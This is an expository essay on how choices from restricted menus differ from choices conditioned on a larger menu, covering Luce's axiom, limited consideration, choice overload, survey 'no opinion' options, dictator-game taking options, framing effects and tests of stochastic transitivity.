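Putting an option on a list does not guarantee that people consider it. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018), Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues tested this with an online experiment in which 2,135 people made 12,297 choices. Participants had to solve a simple mental task to understand each option, and the researchers varied how hard the task was. Together, the participants faced every possible menu of the options. Each menu also included a default that took no effort to understand but was worse than every other option.

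The default made it possible to estimate what people had considered. Since any other option beats it, a participant who takes it has presumably considered nothing else. In Brady and Rehbeck's model, if the empty set has weight 1, then

1 / P_A(default) = Σ w(D), with the sum over all sets D within A, including the empty one.

Suppose people take the default half the time when the only other option is a, and half the time when it is b. Then a and b each have weight 1. With both a and b on the menu, the weights of the four possible sets add up to 3 + w({a, b}). If people take the default a quarter of the time from this menu, the total is 4, so the pair also has weight 1 and the two options come to mind independently. If they take it a third of the time, the total is 3, so the pair has weight 0 and nobody considers both at once. Repeating this calculation from the smallest menus to the largest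 gives every weight, which is why the experiment needed all of the menus.

Aguiar and colleagues then calculated what people would have chosen had they considered everything, and found that a mixture of fixed rankings could produce those choices. Using all the data, they rejected random utility with full attention but did not reject Brady and Rehbeck's model with preferences that vary between people. They rejected Manzini and Mariotti's simpler model, also with varying preferences, except when the options were hardest to understand. They later published the work as *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023).

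Failing to reject a model is weaker than confirming it, especially when the model is flexible. Random utility also fitted the choices at the easiest and hardest difficulty levels when each was taken separately. But it can explain all the levels together only if people's tastes changed with difficulty, whereas a change in attention is enough in Brady and Rehbeck's model.

The researchers estimate that up to 24% of people missed their best option at the hardest level, 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest. So people choosing from a short list of complicated actions may still overlook some options, as they do when acting freely, while people choosing from a short list of simple ones rarely do. Choices from either list may not match the conditioned distribution, because the options people overlook on a page may not be the ones they fail to think of in daily life.

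### Menu size and choice overload

Large menus may also lead people to choose nothing. The best-known evidence is a field experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper described in *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). A tasting table in a grocery store displayed either 24 jams or 6. The large display attracted 60% of passing shoppers and the small one 40%. About 3% of those who stopped at the large display went on to buy jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the small one.

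If buying nothing counts as an option, its share was 97% with the large menu and 70% with the small one. Taken at face value, this violates regularity, the principle that adding options should never make an existing one more popular. The groups were not strictly comparable, because the large display drew in more people, perhaps including some with little interest in jam. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because among all the shoppers who walked past, about 2% bought jam with the large display and 12% with the small one.

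Later experiments have not consistently found such a large effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect of almost zero, with wide variation between studies. Alexander Chernev and colleagues argued in *Choice Overload* (2015) that this variation follows a pattern. In their analysis, overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they were trying to decide with as little effort as possible. Aguiar and colleagues checked their own data for overload, which would have led more people to take the default from larger menus, and found no statistical support for it.

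Shoppers who put off a choice create a restriction error among the jams only if they would have bought a different mix from the shoppers who still buy. If the large display had cut the sales of every jam by nine-tenths, their relative shares would have stayed the same. But suppose half of all shoppers always buy strawberry jam, while the other half are unsure and divide evenly between strawberry and peach. Everybody buys from a table with just these two, so strawberry gets 75% of sales. If 22 exotic jams that no one wants are added and only a tenth of the unsure shoppers still buy, strawberry's conditioned share rises to 95%, because most of the remaining buyers are the ones who always buy strawberry. The restriction error is 0.20, even though no shopper's preference between strawberry and peach has changed.

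Something similar could happen with any free action that people can put off. People with firm preferences are overrepresented among those who act, while an experiment that requires an answer also collects answers from people who would have waited.

### Taking away "none of these"

Surveys can test forced choice directly, because researchers often ask the same question with and without a "no opinion" answer. Let T be favor, oppose and no opinion, and let S be favor and oppose. The conditioned distribution comes from people offered all three answers, excluding those who chose "no opinion". The restricted distribution comes from people offered only favor and oppose, although interviewers usually accept "don't know" from those who insist.

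Many people without an opinion will give one if asked. Kalton and Schuman describe two questions about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of. When interviewers didn't offer a "no opinion" answer, 30% of people took a side, but only 10% or fewer did when it was offered. So at least two-thirds of the people who took a side in the first version would not have done so if they had been offered "no opinion".

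For more familiar topics, Schuman and Presser first asked people whether they had an opinion. This typically raised the share without one by 20 to 25 percentage points. Among the remaining people, the balance of opinion in most cases did not differ significantly from that in the ordinary version, so the restriction error was usually too small to detect.

This is one of the more encouraging results for Luce's axiom, but a test with so few displaced people would miss sizable errors. As in the canteen, the error is the share of people displaced times the difference between their answers and everyone else's. If a quarter of people are displaced and favor a proposal by 70 to 30, while the others split evenly, the error is 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05. A survey with 750 people in each group would probably not detect that. If S were so rare that nearly everyone was displaced, the same difference in opinion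 would produce an error of nearly 0.20.

Results for middle answers, such as "about the same", are less consistent. Kalton and Schuman report that offering one raised its share by 10 to 20 points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 points in another. The middle answer drew proportionately from both sides in the first series, as Luce's axiom requires, but not in two of three comparable experiments from the second. Schwarz and Hippler cite further studies in which offering a middle answer changed the balance between the two sides, and call for research on when this happens.

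Having no opinion is also not always a fixed state. In one study that Schwarz and Hippler describe, everyone who had just reported having no opinion on an issue gave one when the interviewer asked the actual question, apparently because the opening question had led them to expect a harder one. People who decline to choose may therefore be indifferent, unsure, or expecting the choice to take more effort than it does, and there is no reason for these groups to choose alike once they have to.

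### Random errors

People also choose carelessly. Krosnick and Presser describe survey respondents who stop searching their memories and select any answer that looks reasonable, or even an arbitrary one. They expect this to happen more when questions are difficult and respondents are tired or unmotivated. Such errors hardly affect the measured frequency of common actions, but they can outnumber the deliberate choices of a rare one.

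Suppose participants pick at random from a list of n options on a fraction ε of occasions, and otherwise choose x with probability p(x). Then x's observed share is

(1 − ε) × p(x) + ε/n.

If 1% of choices are errors spread evenly over 100 options, each option is chosen by accident once in 10,000 choices. Suppose S contains two actions that people deliberately choose only once in 100,000 choices combined, picking the first nine times out of ten. Accidental choices from S then outnumber deliberate ones by about 20 to 1, so the conditioned distribution is 52% to 48%. If the experimenter offers only these two actions, and participants have the same preference and error rate, they choose the first 89.6% of the time. In this case, the restricted menu reflects what people intend to do much more accurately than choices from the full list, even with a large sample.

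Position on the list can cause similar errors. According to Pew Research Center, people tend to pick answers near the end of a list they hear over the phone and near the top of one they read. Shuffling the order for each participant is the standard remedy, but it only spreads the extra choices evenly over the options. That is good enough for a common answer, but a rare one still gains choices that are due only to its position.

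People also make errors when they act freely, but these tend to resemble what they meant to do rather than being random picks from everything they could do. A tired office worker, for example, might email the wrong person or delete the wrong file. If the aim is to predict what people will actually do, the conditioned distribution should include these slips. Telling someone to choose between emailing the wrong person and deleting the wrong file would not reproduce them, because a person who does either on instruction is not making a slip.

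## What a menu tells the person choosing

People who choose from a short list usually know that somebody drew it up, and they may infer things from its contents that change how much they value each option. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and Howard Raiffa described a man who walks into an unfamiliar restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon or steak. He would order steak in a good restaurant, but he doesn't trust this one, so he orders salmon. The waiter then returns to say that snails and frogs' legs are also available. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak because he infers that a restaurant serving them is probably good.

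Suppose the diner believes that 30% of such restaurants are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones serve snails. Steak is worth 10 to him at a good restaurant and 2 at a bad one, while salmon is worth 6 at either. If the menu has no snails, the chance that the restaurant is good falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.63), or 9%, and steak is worth 2.7 on average, less than salmon. If the menu has snails, the chance rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%, and steak is worth 8.2 on average, more than salmon.

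Suppose 100 diners all reason this way, except that five of them love snails. From the full menu, 95 order steak and five order snails, so everyone who orders either salmon or steak chooses steak. If the menu lists only salmon and steak, all 100 order salmon. The restriction error is 1, the largest possible, even though nobody has made a mistake. Luce and Raiffa dealt with such cases by assuming that new options give no information about the state of the world. In a real restaurant, the waiter could get much the same result by explaining that the kitchen normally serves snails but has run out.

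That remedy fails in an example from the economist Amartya Sen's work on menu-dependent choice in the 1990s. A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so she politely takes nothing. She would have taken one if there had been two. Suppose that 90 of 100 guests are like her and the other ten never want fruit. With two apples in the basket, 45 guests take the first apple, 45 take the second and ten take nothing. Among the guests who take either the first apple or nothing, the first apple's share is therefore 45/55, or 82%. If it is the only apple, its share is zero. Telling the guests that there used to be a second apple wouldn't help, because taking the last one would still leave none for anyone else.

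In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option is informative, as the snails were, but here it makes an existing option less attractive.

A theorist can preserve IIA by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when there is another" as different options. But then the two menus no longer share that apple, so the axiom no longer determines how choices from one carry over to the other.

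### Giving when taking is possible

Economists have studied this kind of menu dependence with real money in the dictator game, in which a "dictator" decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say. In the usual version, more than 60% of dictators give something. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) added the option of taking. Students at the University of Maryland each received $5, and the dictators received another $5, which they could share in steps of 50 cents. One group of dictators could only give, a second could also take $1 from the stranger, and a third could also take up to $5. In the first group, 71% gave something, compared with 35% in the second and 10% in the third.

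A fall of this kind doesn't by itself contradict Luce's axiom, which fails only if dictators who choose not to take money divide it differently from dictators who can't take any. In the second group, where dictators could take $1, the average transfer was $0.33, so the 46 dictators together gave about $15 more than they took. The 16 who gave averaged about $1.55 each, or $25 in total, which implies that about ten dictators took $1.

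| | Could only give (24 people) | Could also take $1 (46 people) | The same group without the takers (about 36 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took $1 | – | 22% | – |
| Gave nothing | 29% | 43% | 56% |
| Gave something | 71% | 35% | 44% |
| Average transfer | $1.33 | $0.33 | $0.69 |

The first column is the restricted distribution and the last is the conditioned one. The restriction error is at least 0.26, and would be larger if the amounts given also differed. They probably did, since dictators who gave something averaged $1.88 when they could only give and $1.55 when they could also take. List reports that the distribution of positive offers shifts when taking is possible.

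These groups are small, and the number of takers is an estimate. If the estimate is right, adding the taking option raised the share who gave nothing from 29% to 43%, which would break regularity. But *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, by Cox, List and colleagues, reports that in the same data $1.50 was the only amount, including zero, that a larger share chose when taking was possible. This is hard to reconcile with List's averages, so the 44% is best treated as approximate.

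*Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) made a similar comparison before List. Dictators could give up to seven units of money, and in one version they could also take up to two. Again the taking option made people much less generous. According to Cox and colleagues, the only non-negative amount that gained share in one of these experiments was again 1.50, which two people chose. Regularity therefore more or less held, but the restriction error could still be large.

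Later studies repeated the comparison with other groups. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, recruited Danish adults through the national statistics office and ran the game over the internet. In one pair of treatments the money was a windfall, and in the other both players had earned it by counting colored cells in a grid. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out*, tested students in the Czech Republic. In half the treatments, recipients chose whether to enter the game, much as people choose whether to ask for help, and in the other half a random device decided.

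Both papers report enough to put limits on the conditioned shares, meaning the shares of non-takers who gave. In the Danish windfall game, the median transfer was zero, so at least 55 of the 109 dictators who could take did not. Since 37 gave, at most 67% of the non-takers gave. The average transfer was negative and nobody could take more than 100 kroner, so at least 45% of the non-takers gave. In the Czech games, the median dictator took money, so at most half of the dictators did not take.

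| Experiment | Gave, if they could only give | Gave, if they could also take | Gave, among those who could take but didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, taking up to $1 | 71% | 35% | about 44% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, windfall | 74% | 34% | 45–67% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, earned money | 71% | 36% | 50–70% |
| Abraham and Krčál, random entry | 64% | 42% | at least 84% |
| Abraham and Krčál, voluntary entry | 50% | 43% | at least 89% |

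Giving falls in every row when taking becomes possible, and Abraham and Krčál describe their random-entry result as a replication of List's. But the restricted menu makes people look more generous than the conditioned distribution does in List's experiment and less generous in theirs, so the restriction errors are in opposite directions. In their experiment, the gap is at least 0.21 with random entry, which could be chance in groups this small, and at least 0.39 with voluntary entry, which is unlikely to be chance.

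Two opposing effects can explain the difference. Removing the taking option leaves would-be takers in the game, and many of them give nothing, which lowers the share who give. It also makes giving nothing the most selfish choice available, which pushes people to give. The second effect seems to have been stronger in Maryland, where many dictators gave nothing even when they could take. In the Czech random-entry game, almost everyone who didn't give took money instead, and at most three of the 38 dictators gave exactly zero. Yet the share who gave was 22 percentage points higher when taking was not allowed, so most of that increase must come from people who would have taken money if allowed.

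Cox and colleagues also compare two versions of a game in which the first player can send money, which is tripled, to the second player, who can send some back. In one version, the first player can also take up to half of the second player's $10. First players who could take but didn't sent $4 on average, and those who couldn't take sent $5.97. Amounts sent ranged from $0 to $10, so the $1.97 difference in averages means the restriction error is at least 0.20. Any would-be takers who sent nothing when they couldn't take would have lowered the second average, so they can't explain why it was higher.

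### Why the taking option matters

List suggests that people use the menu to work out which social norm applies. When an experimenter hands a dictator money and asks only whether they would like to share it, giving nothing is the most selfish choice. If the dictator can also take money, giving nothing shows some restraint. Abraham and Krčál measured part of this directly by asking dictators what they thought recipients expected. With random entry, the average answer was a gift of 25 units when dictators could only give, but a loss of 17 units when they could also take (25 units were worth one euro). With voluntary entry, the average fell only from a gift of 44 units to a gift of 24, a statistically insignificant drop. Abraham and Krčál think people rely less on the menu when the game resembles a real request for help, although their test of whether voluntary entry reduced the menu's effect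 on giving was inconclusive.

Dictators might also read the menu as information about whose money it is. Someone allowed to take the stranger's money may conclude that all of it is theirs. To remove this uncertainty, Cappelen and colleagues had both players do the same counting task for the same pay. The taking option reduced giving about as much as before, so confusion about ownership is not the main cause, at least in Denmark.

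A different explanation is that dictators care about the size of their own sacrifice. Economists call people impure altruists if they value both the recipient's welfare and the "warm glow" of having contributed to it. *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2011) found that this description fitted the choices of 66% of dictators, while only 40% chose as if they cared about the final payoffs alone. Impure altruism could account for List's result if not taking feels the same as giving. A dictator who can't take anything would then have to hand over money to feel any glow, but one who could take up to $5 would feel as if they had given $5 just by leaving the stranger's money alone. Edward Millner, one of the researchers, told VCU News (2014) that List's finding therefore need not violate basic economic principles.

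The theory predicts that if not taking is the same as giving, only the possible final payoffs should matter, not who holds the money at the start. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014), in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games*, kept the possible payoffs the same and varied how much of the $20 the dictator started with. Cox and colleagues report that recipients ended up with $4.05 on average when the dictator started with everything and $6.31 when the recipient did, with averages of $5.01, $5.61 and $6.59 in between. Taking apparently feels worse than failing to give, so Korenok and colleagues concluded that not taking isn't equivalent to giving and that impure altruism doesn't explain the data. Cox and colleagues caution that each participant was paid both as a dictator and as a recipient, which could have influenced their choices.

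Cox and colleagues propose instead that people judge an allocation against a moral reference point with two parts:

dictator's part = ½ × (what the dictator keeps after the most generous choice + what the dictator started with)

recipient's part = what the recipient gets after the most selfish choice.

For example, if a dictator starts with $27 and can give up to $8, the dictator's part of the reference point is (19 + 27)/2, or $23. If a second dictator starts with $19 and can give or take up to $8, it is (11 + 19)/2, or $15. The recipient's part is $3 in both cases. The theory predicts that a dictator keeps at least as much when their own part is higher, so the first dictator should keep at least as much as the second if both could make the second's choice.

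To test this, 306 students each made two decisions about how to split $30. Standard rational choice theory requires a person who picks a split from a large menu to pick it again from any smaller menu that includes it. Of the 269 dictators for whom the standard theory made a prediction, 50% chose as it predicts, and 78% chose as the reference points predict. However, the reference-point theory is easier to satisfy, because it usually predicts only the direction of a change and also allows no change. The changes also nearly canceled out. On average, the amount these dictators kept moved only 19 cents in the predicted direction, which could be chance. Much of the inconsistency may therefore be noise, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of first players who sent money.

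In an earlier version of the study, Cox, List and colleagues (2016) ran a similar game with 329 children aged three to seven, who shared stickers. As with adults, recipients ended up with more when dictators couldn't take from them. If children this young respond to the menu, the effect probably doesn't require much thought about what economists want to see.

### Experimenter demand

Bardsley favors a less flattering explanation, that dictators give because they think the experiment is about giving. Psychologists call it experimenter demand when participants guess what a study is for and act accordingly. A menu gives them a strong hint, because if every available action is a gift of some size, the study is presumably about generosity.

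*Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes an experiment in which people could share gambling chips with a stranger. In two of the three conditions, they didn't know they were in an experiment, and none of the 60 people in those conditions gave any chips away. In the third condition they did know, and the essay attributes all the giving to that knowledge. With 60 people, the true rate of giving without that knowledge could be as high as about 5%, which is still far below the usual laboratory rate. The essay also warns against reading too much into one study of one population.

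Other experiments suggest that hints from the experimenter often have only a modest effect. In 2018 the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth told participants in 11 standard tasks which result the researchers expected. They estimated that typical demand effects could shift the results by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. This is less reassuring for restricted menus than for studies in which everyone sees the same options and hears slightly different hints, because removing options changes both the hint and the choices through which people can respond to it.

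### The same options in different words

Adding a taking option changes what people can do, whereas a framing experiment changes only how the same options are described. Moffatt and Zevallos (2021) draw this distinction when reviewing these studies in *A Kuhn–Tucker model for behaviour in dictator games*. The two changes have opposite effects. Dictators who could already give become less generous when they can also take, but people are more generous when a choice is described as taking than when it is described as giving. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, found this framing effect across 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions. An influential review of dictator games found no significant effect of adding a taking option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this result to how the review had coded the studies and found a substantial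 effect when they redid the analysis.

In the best-known framing experiment, from 1981, Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program. The outcomes were the same in both versions, so two restricted-menu distributions over the same options differed by 0.50.

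In 2014 a collaboration led by the psychologist Richard Klein repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. It found a clear effect, equivalent to a difference of roughly 27 percentage points, about half as large as in the original.

Some of the framing effect may come from how people interpret the wording. The psychologist David Mandel argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the first program look better than when it is described as 400 people who "will die". Mandel found no framing effect when the problem specified exact numbers, but other researchers still found one after removing the ambiguity. Either explanation creates a practical problem for restricted menus, because an experimenter has to describe the options and people acting freely may never have described them to themselves.

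### "Choose only from these"

An instruction to choose from a list frames the choice, and people can interpret it in several ways. A manager who tells an employee to pick one of two suppliers seems to be recommending both. A student given the same instruction by an examiner will look for the right answer. Someone told to choose between two things they normally may not do will probably assume that both are now allowed. The same two options could produce a different distribution of choices in each case, and none of these distributions need match what people do without an instruction.

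Permission made an unusual act common in List's third group. Few students would take $5 from a stranger on campus, but more than half of these dictators took money when the experiment allowed it, and the median amount was $4.50. Permission didn't remove every scruple, though. When both players had earned their money, with the dictators earning twice as much, 13 of 47 dictators took some and 66% neither gave nor took.

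Permission can also change how people carry out a forbidden act. In the canteen, customers who rarely steal mostly hide the food under a napkin so the staff won't notice. If the canteen asks them to steal lunch by one method or the other, they have less reason to hide it. Suppose half of those who would have hidden the food now walk out with a full tray. Walkouts then make up 55% of the experiment's thefts, instead of 11%. Because walkouts make up 83% of real thefts, the restriction error falls from 0.72 to 0.27. The experiment looks more accurate only because two errors partly cancel. The extra walkouts come from ordinary customers who have permission, not from the habitual thieves who walk out without it.

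People who must choose between harmful acts also choose for different reasons than people who commit them unprompted. Suppose an experimenter tells office workers to choose between leaking a colleague's salary and deleting the colleague's files. Most would never do either, so they will probably look for whichever does less damage. A worker who does either unprompted is more likely to have a grudge or something to gain, and may choose the act that does more damage. A menu of harmful acts that omits doing nothing can therefore measure which harm decent people find most excusable.

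A menu can also be too narrow without forcing anyone to do harm. *Rarer Actions* (2022) criticizes both games in which people can only give and games in which they can only take, because each restricts people to one kind of behavior. Cox and colleagues discuss a 2003 experiment by James Andreoni, William Harbaugh and Lise Vesterlund in which a player could pay to reward or punish someone who had sent them money. Players who could do both punished more than players who could only punish, which regularity rules out for choices made in the same situation. An experimenter who offered only punishments would therefore have underestimated how harshly people punish when they can also reward.

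For rare harmful acts, refusal is the option that matters most, because nearly everyone chooses it. If the menu omits it, almost all the choices come from people who would normally have refused. Adding it would let them behave more as they normally do, but nearly all of them would then refuse, and the experimenter would again have to wait for the rare person who doesn't.

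## Experiments that measured both the large menu and its subsets

Researchers can avoid waiting for rare events by studying options that people often choose. Several experiments have offered the same options on a large menu and on smaller ones, so their data contain both the conditioned and the restricted distributions. The oldest are about perception. A listener identifying a syllable heard through noise is choosing from a menu of answers, and mistakes spread those choices over several syllables.

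### Confusing sounds and letters

In 1957 Frank Clarke tested the constant-ratio rule, which applies IIA to each sound separately. Under this rule, when a listener hears "ba", the odds of answering "ba" rather than "da" do not depend on which other answers the experimenter allows. Listeners identified six syllables in noise in one task, and chose from only three of the six in others. Clarke predicted the three-syllable results by conditioning the six-syllable results on the three available answers.

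Suppose listeners who hear "ba" answer "ba" 70% of the time, "da" 12%, "ga" 8%, and one of three other syllables 10%. If only "ba", "da" and "ga" are allowed, the rule predicts 78%, 13% and 9%. *Tests of the ratio rule in categorization* (Wills, Reimers and colleagues, 2000) reports that 95% of such predictions in Clarke's experiment were within 0.1 of the observed shares. If all three predictions for a syllable are that close, its restriction error is below 0.1. Other studies, including Pollack and Decker (1960), reached similar conclusions for a variety of stimuli.

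Wills and colleagues object that such studies didn't compare the rule with any alternative, so another formula might have predicted the answers just as well. This is a good reason not to treat the results as proof of the rule, but it matters less for the restriction error, which is the size of the gap, whatever theory explains it.

A bigger limitation is that the correct answer was always on the menu. Listeners in Clarke's three-syllable tasks heard only those three syllables, so restricting the menu ruled out only mistakes. In the "ba" example, it rules out 10% of answers, so the restriction error cannot exceed 0.10 if the other listeners answer as before. This is very different from having to choose between two rare actions, where what the person would normally do is unavailable.

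Townsend and Landon (1982), in *An experimental and theoretical investigation of the constant-ratio rule*, compared the rule with other models of how people confuse letters. One of these, the similarity choice model, separates what people see from what they tend to say. The probability of answering j when the letter is i is

s_ij b_j / Σ_k s_ik b_k,

where s_ij is the similarity of the two letters, b_j is the person's bias toward answering j, and k runs over the allowed answers. If similarities and biases are the same for every set of letters, the constant-ratio rule follows. If people favor some answers more when the set changes, the rule fails even though the letters look the same as before.

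### Forbidding an answer

Wills and colleagues came closer to a real restriction by removing an answer while still showing people the evidence for it. They taught people three categories, a, b and c, using pictures made up of 12 small symbols. Each category had its own typical symbols. In the test, each picture of interest had four symbols from a and eight split between b and c in varying proportions. One group of 12 people could answer a, b or c, and another group of 12 could answer only b or c.

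Under Luce's axiom, forbidding answer a should raise the shares of b and c by the same percentage, P(a)/(1 − P(a)), where P(a) is the share of answers that went to a when it was allowed. The table compares this prediction with the actual rise, using the curves that Wills and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Symbols supporting an answer | Predicted rise in its share | Actual rise in its share |
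|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 248% |
| 2 | 47% | 133% |
| 4 | 52% | 57% |
| 6 | 47% | 20% |
| 8 | 33% | 22% |

The prediction is nearly right when b and c have equal support, and far off when one of them has none. The curves imply that an answer with no supporting symbols got about 3% of choices when all three answers were available, which is 5% of the choices other than a. When a was forbidden, it got about 12%. The restriction error is only about 0.07, but the unsupported answer was chosen more than twice as often as conditioning predicts. These figures are rough because each group had only 12 people. An earlier version of the experiment, with 24 people, showed a similar overall pattern, but the curves fitted its data poorly.

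Wills and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people choose the answer with the most support after adding random noise that is not double exponential. The leading option then has a larger share under conditioning than on the restricted menu, as in the earlier example of a customer who nearly always wants curry. Their full model also assumes that people need a smaller lead in support to choose an answer when there are only two. If so, a shorter menu can make people less careful as well as limiting their options.

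A third group of 12 could still answer a, but their pictures had four unfamiliar symbols in place of the a symbols. This made a less attractive without forbidding it, and its share fell from about 30% to about 11%. An answer with no supporting symbols lost more than a third of its share, although Luce's axiom predicts that b and c should both gain in equal proportion. Forbidding a had more than tripled the share of such an answer. Wills and colleagues suggest that people were more cautious with unfamiliar pictures. Making common actions unappealing may therefore affect choices among the remaining actions differently from prohibiting them.

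### Every menu of five lotteries

Experiments on preferences usually compare one pair with one menu of three. Testing everything that random utility implies requires choices from every menu, and few researchers have collected them. The online experiment on limited attention collected them, as did the lottery experiment by McCausland and colleagues, in which only four of 141 people gave strong evidence against random utility.

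Five lotteries make 26 menus of two or more, and each person chose from each menu six times. The experimenters mixed in 40 choices among other lotteries to make it harder for people to remember their earlier answers, and they played one of each person's choices for real money. They took the five lotteries from a 1969 experiment by Tversky and updated the prizes. Lotteries with a better chance of winning had smaller prizes but higher average payoffs. Tversky had expected people to compare the prizes when two lotteries had similar odds and the average payoffs when the odds were far apart, which can lead them to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

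McCausland and colleagues calculated how much the data changed the probability that each person satisfies random utility. Random utility is so restrictive that this probability started at only about 6%. Supporting data could therefore raise it at most 17-fold, while contrary data could lower it by any factor. It rose for 115 people, but by a factor of more than 2.7 for only 22 of them. For the four exceptions, it fell below 0.1%. Together, the data suggest that between 80% and 96% of people satisfy random utility.

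This barely constrains the restriction error, though. Suppose a person choosing among all five lotteries picks each of two particular lotteries 20% of the time. Random utility still allows a restriction error of up to 0.30 for that pair. The data are also too sparse to measure any one person's error, since only two or three of that person's six choices from the full menu would fall within the pair. Pooling everyone would give 846 choices per menu, but it would add the error that comes from mixing people with different tastes.

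### Thirty-two kinds of choice

The population experiment by McCausland and colleagues deliberately measures that mixture. In August 2017, 1,042 Canadian adults answered 32 questions online, such as which pizza they would choose, which painting they liked best, or which of several countries had the largest population. Each question had five possible answers. Each person saw only one menu per question, so nobody's answer could depend on having seen a different menu for the same question. For each question, about 40 people chose from each of the 26 menus.

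Groups of 40 are large enough for testing some general rules, but small for measuring a restriction error. Take two answers that together get 40% of choices from the full menu. About 16 people choose one of them from the full menu, and 40 choose between them when no other answer is offered. If both groups really split evenly, the difference between their observed shares has a standard error of

√(0.25/16 + 0.25/40) ≈ 0.15.

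The gap would therefore have to be about 0.29 to be statistically significant. With no restriction error, chance would still produce an average gap of 0.12. The average raw gap over all 320 pairs in the experiment would overstate the error, so an analyst would need to subtract the part due to sampling.

McCausland and colleagues instead tested seven conditions that Luce's axiom implies. If any one fails, so does the axiom, but choices can meet all seven and still violate it. Overall, the evidence favored regularity and random utility, but two of the other conditions failed clearly in some of the 32 domains.

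#### Strong stochastic transitivity

One of these conditions, strong stochastic transitivity, concerns only choices from pairs. If p(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, the condition requires that whenever p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least one half, p(x, z) is at least as large as both. Luce's axiom implies this because it makes the odds of x against z equal to the odds of x against y times the odds of y against z. Both factors are at least 1, so the product is at least as large as each.

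The data gave very strong evidence against the condition in a domain called Charity, where people chose how a donor should divide $100. The five divisions included these three:

- A: $90 to arthritis research and $10 to a cancer society
- B: $35 to arthritis research, $60 to the cancer society and $5 to a firearm-rights group
- D: $10 to arthritis research, $80 to the cancer society and $10 to the firearm-rights group

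The test covers the domain as a whole, so it doesn't identify which divisions caused the failure, but A, B and D could have. Suppose 50% of people rank them A, B, D, another 30% rank them B, D, A, and the remaining 20% rank them D, B, A. Then 80% prefer B to D, and half prefer D to A. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80% to prefer B to A, but only half do. B and D are similar, as the red and blue buses were, so most people can prefer B to D without B being chosen over A any more often than D is.

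These rankings also produce restriction errors. From a menu of all three, 50% choose A, 30% B and 20% D.

| Pair offered | Conditioned shares | Restricted shares | Restriction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62.5% and 37.5% | 50% and 50% | 0.125 |
| A and D | 71% and 29% | 50% and 50% | 0.21 |
| B and D | 60% and 40% | 80% and 20% | 0.20 |

More generally, if choices from each of the three pairs matched choices from the full menu conditioned on that pair, the odds would multiply as Luce's axiom requires and the condition would hold. If the condition fails, at least one pair must have a restriction error, even if the experimenter never offers all three options together.

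In most of the other domains, the evidence about strong stochastic transitivity was moderate at best. It was much stronger in a few, including Pizzas, Travel, Radio formats and Charity, but it supported the condition in some of these and contradicted it in others. Testing the condition on one kind of choice therefore gives little evidence about whether it holds for another.

#### The multiplicative inequality

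The other condition that failed is the multiplicative inequality, already described for menus of three. In its general form, for any menus A and B that both contain x, it requires

P_{A∪B}(x) ≥ P_A(x) × P_B(x),

where A∪B is the menu with every option from either one. To see why Luce's axiom implies it, let x have weight v, and let the other options have total weights a in menu A and b in menu B. The product on the right is then

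v² / [(v + a)(v + b)] = v / (v + a + b + ab/v).

On the combined menu, x gets at least v/(v + a + b), which is larger than the product because its denominator lacks the term ab/v. For example, with three equally attractive options, x gets a third of choices from the combined menu, while the product is a quarter.

The inequality failed decisively in three domains. In Payoffs, people chose between payments ranging from $200 immediately to $465 in four years. In Itineraries I, they traded off time in the air against time waiting between flights. In Latitude, they had to say which of five cities was farthest north.

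An option that is everyone's second choice violates the inequality. Suppose half of people are impatient and rank $200 now first, $255 in a year second and $465 in four years third, while the other half have the opposite ranking. The middle payment then wins half the time against each of the others, so the product of those two shares is a quarter, but nobody picks it from all three. Conditioning the three-option choices on the two earliest payments gives $200 now a share of 100%, but it gets 50% when only those two are offered. The restriction error is 0.50, in the opposite direction from the compromise effect, in which the middle option does better on the larger menu.

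The test does not show that this happened, and real tastes are surely less neatly opposed. But both conditions can fail for a group in which everyone has a fixed ranking, so the rejections are not evidence that individuals choose inconsistently. They do show that Luce's axiom is wrong for these groups, which is what matters for predicting a population's unrestricted choices from its restricted ones.

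Such failures also occur when a question has a correct answer, as the question about cities' latitudes does. People differ in what they know or how they guess, and their mistakes, like their preferences, can depend on which cities are on the menu. Among people who saw just two cities, 32 of 40 correctly chose London over Paris and 36 of 40 chose Vancouver over Seattle.

### How many choices a test needs

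*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports that Luce, in his 1959 book, estimated that even comparing one pair with one menu of three would take thousands of choices. By a modern calculation, a researcher needs about 1,570 usable choices (choices of either option in the pair) from each menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in a share near one half. If the third option takes a third of the choices from the larger menu, the test needs about 3,900 choices in all, which is consistent with Luce's estimate.

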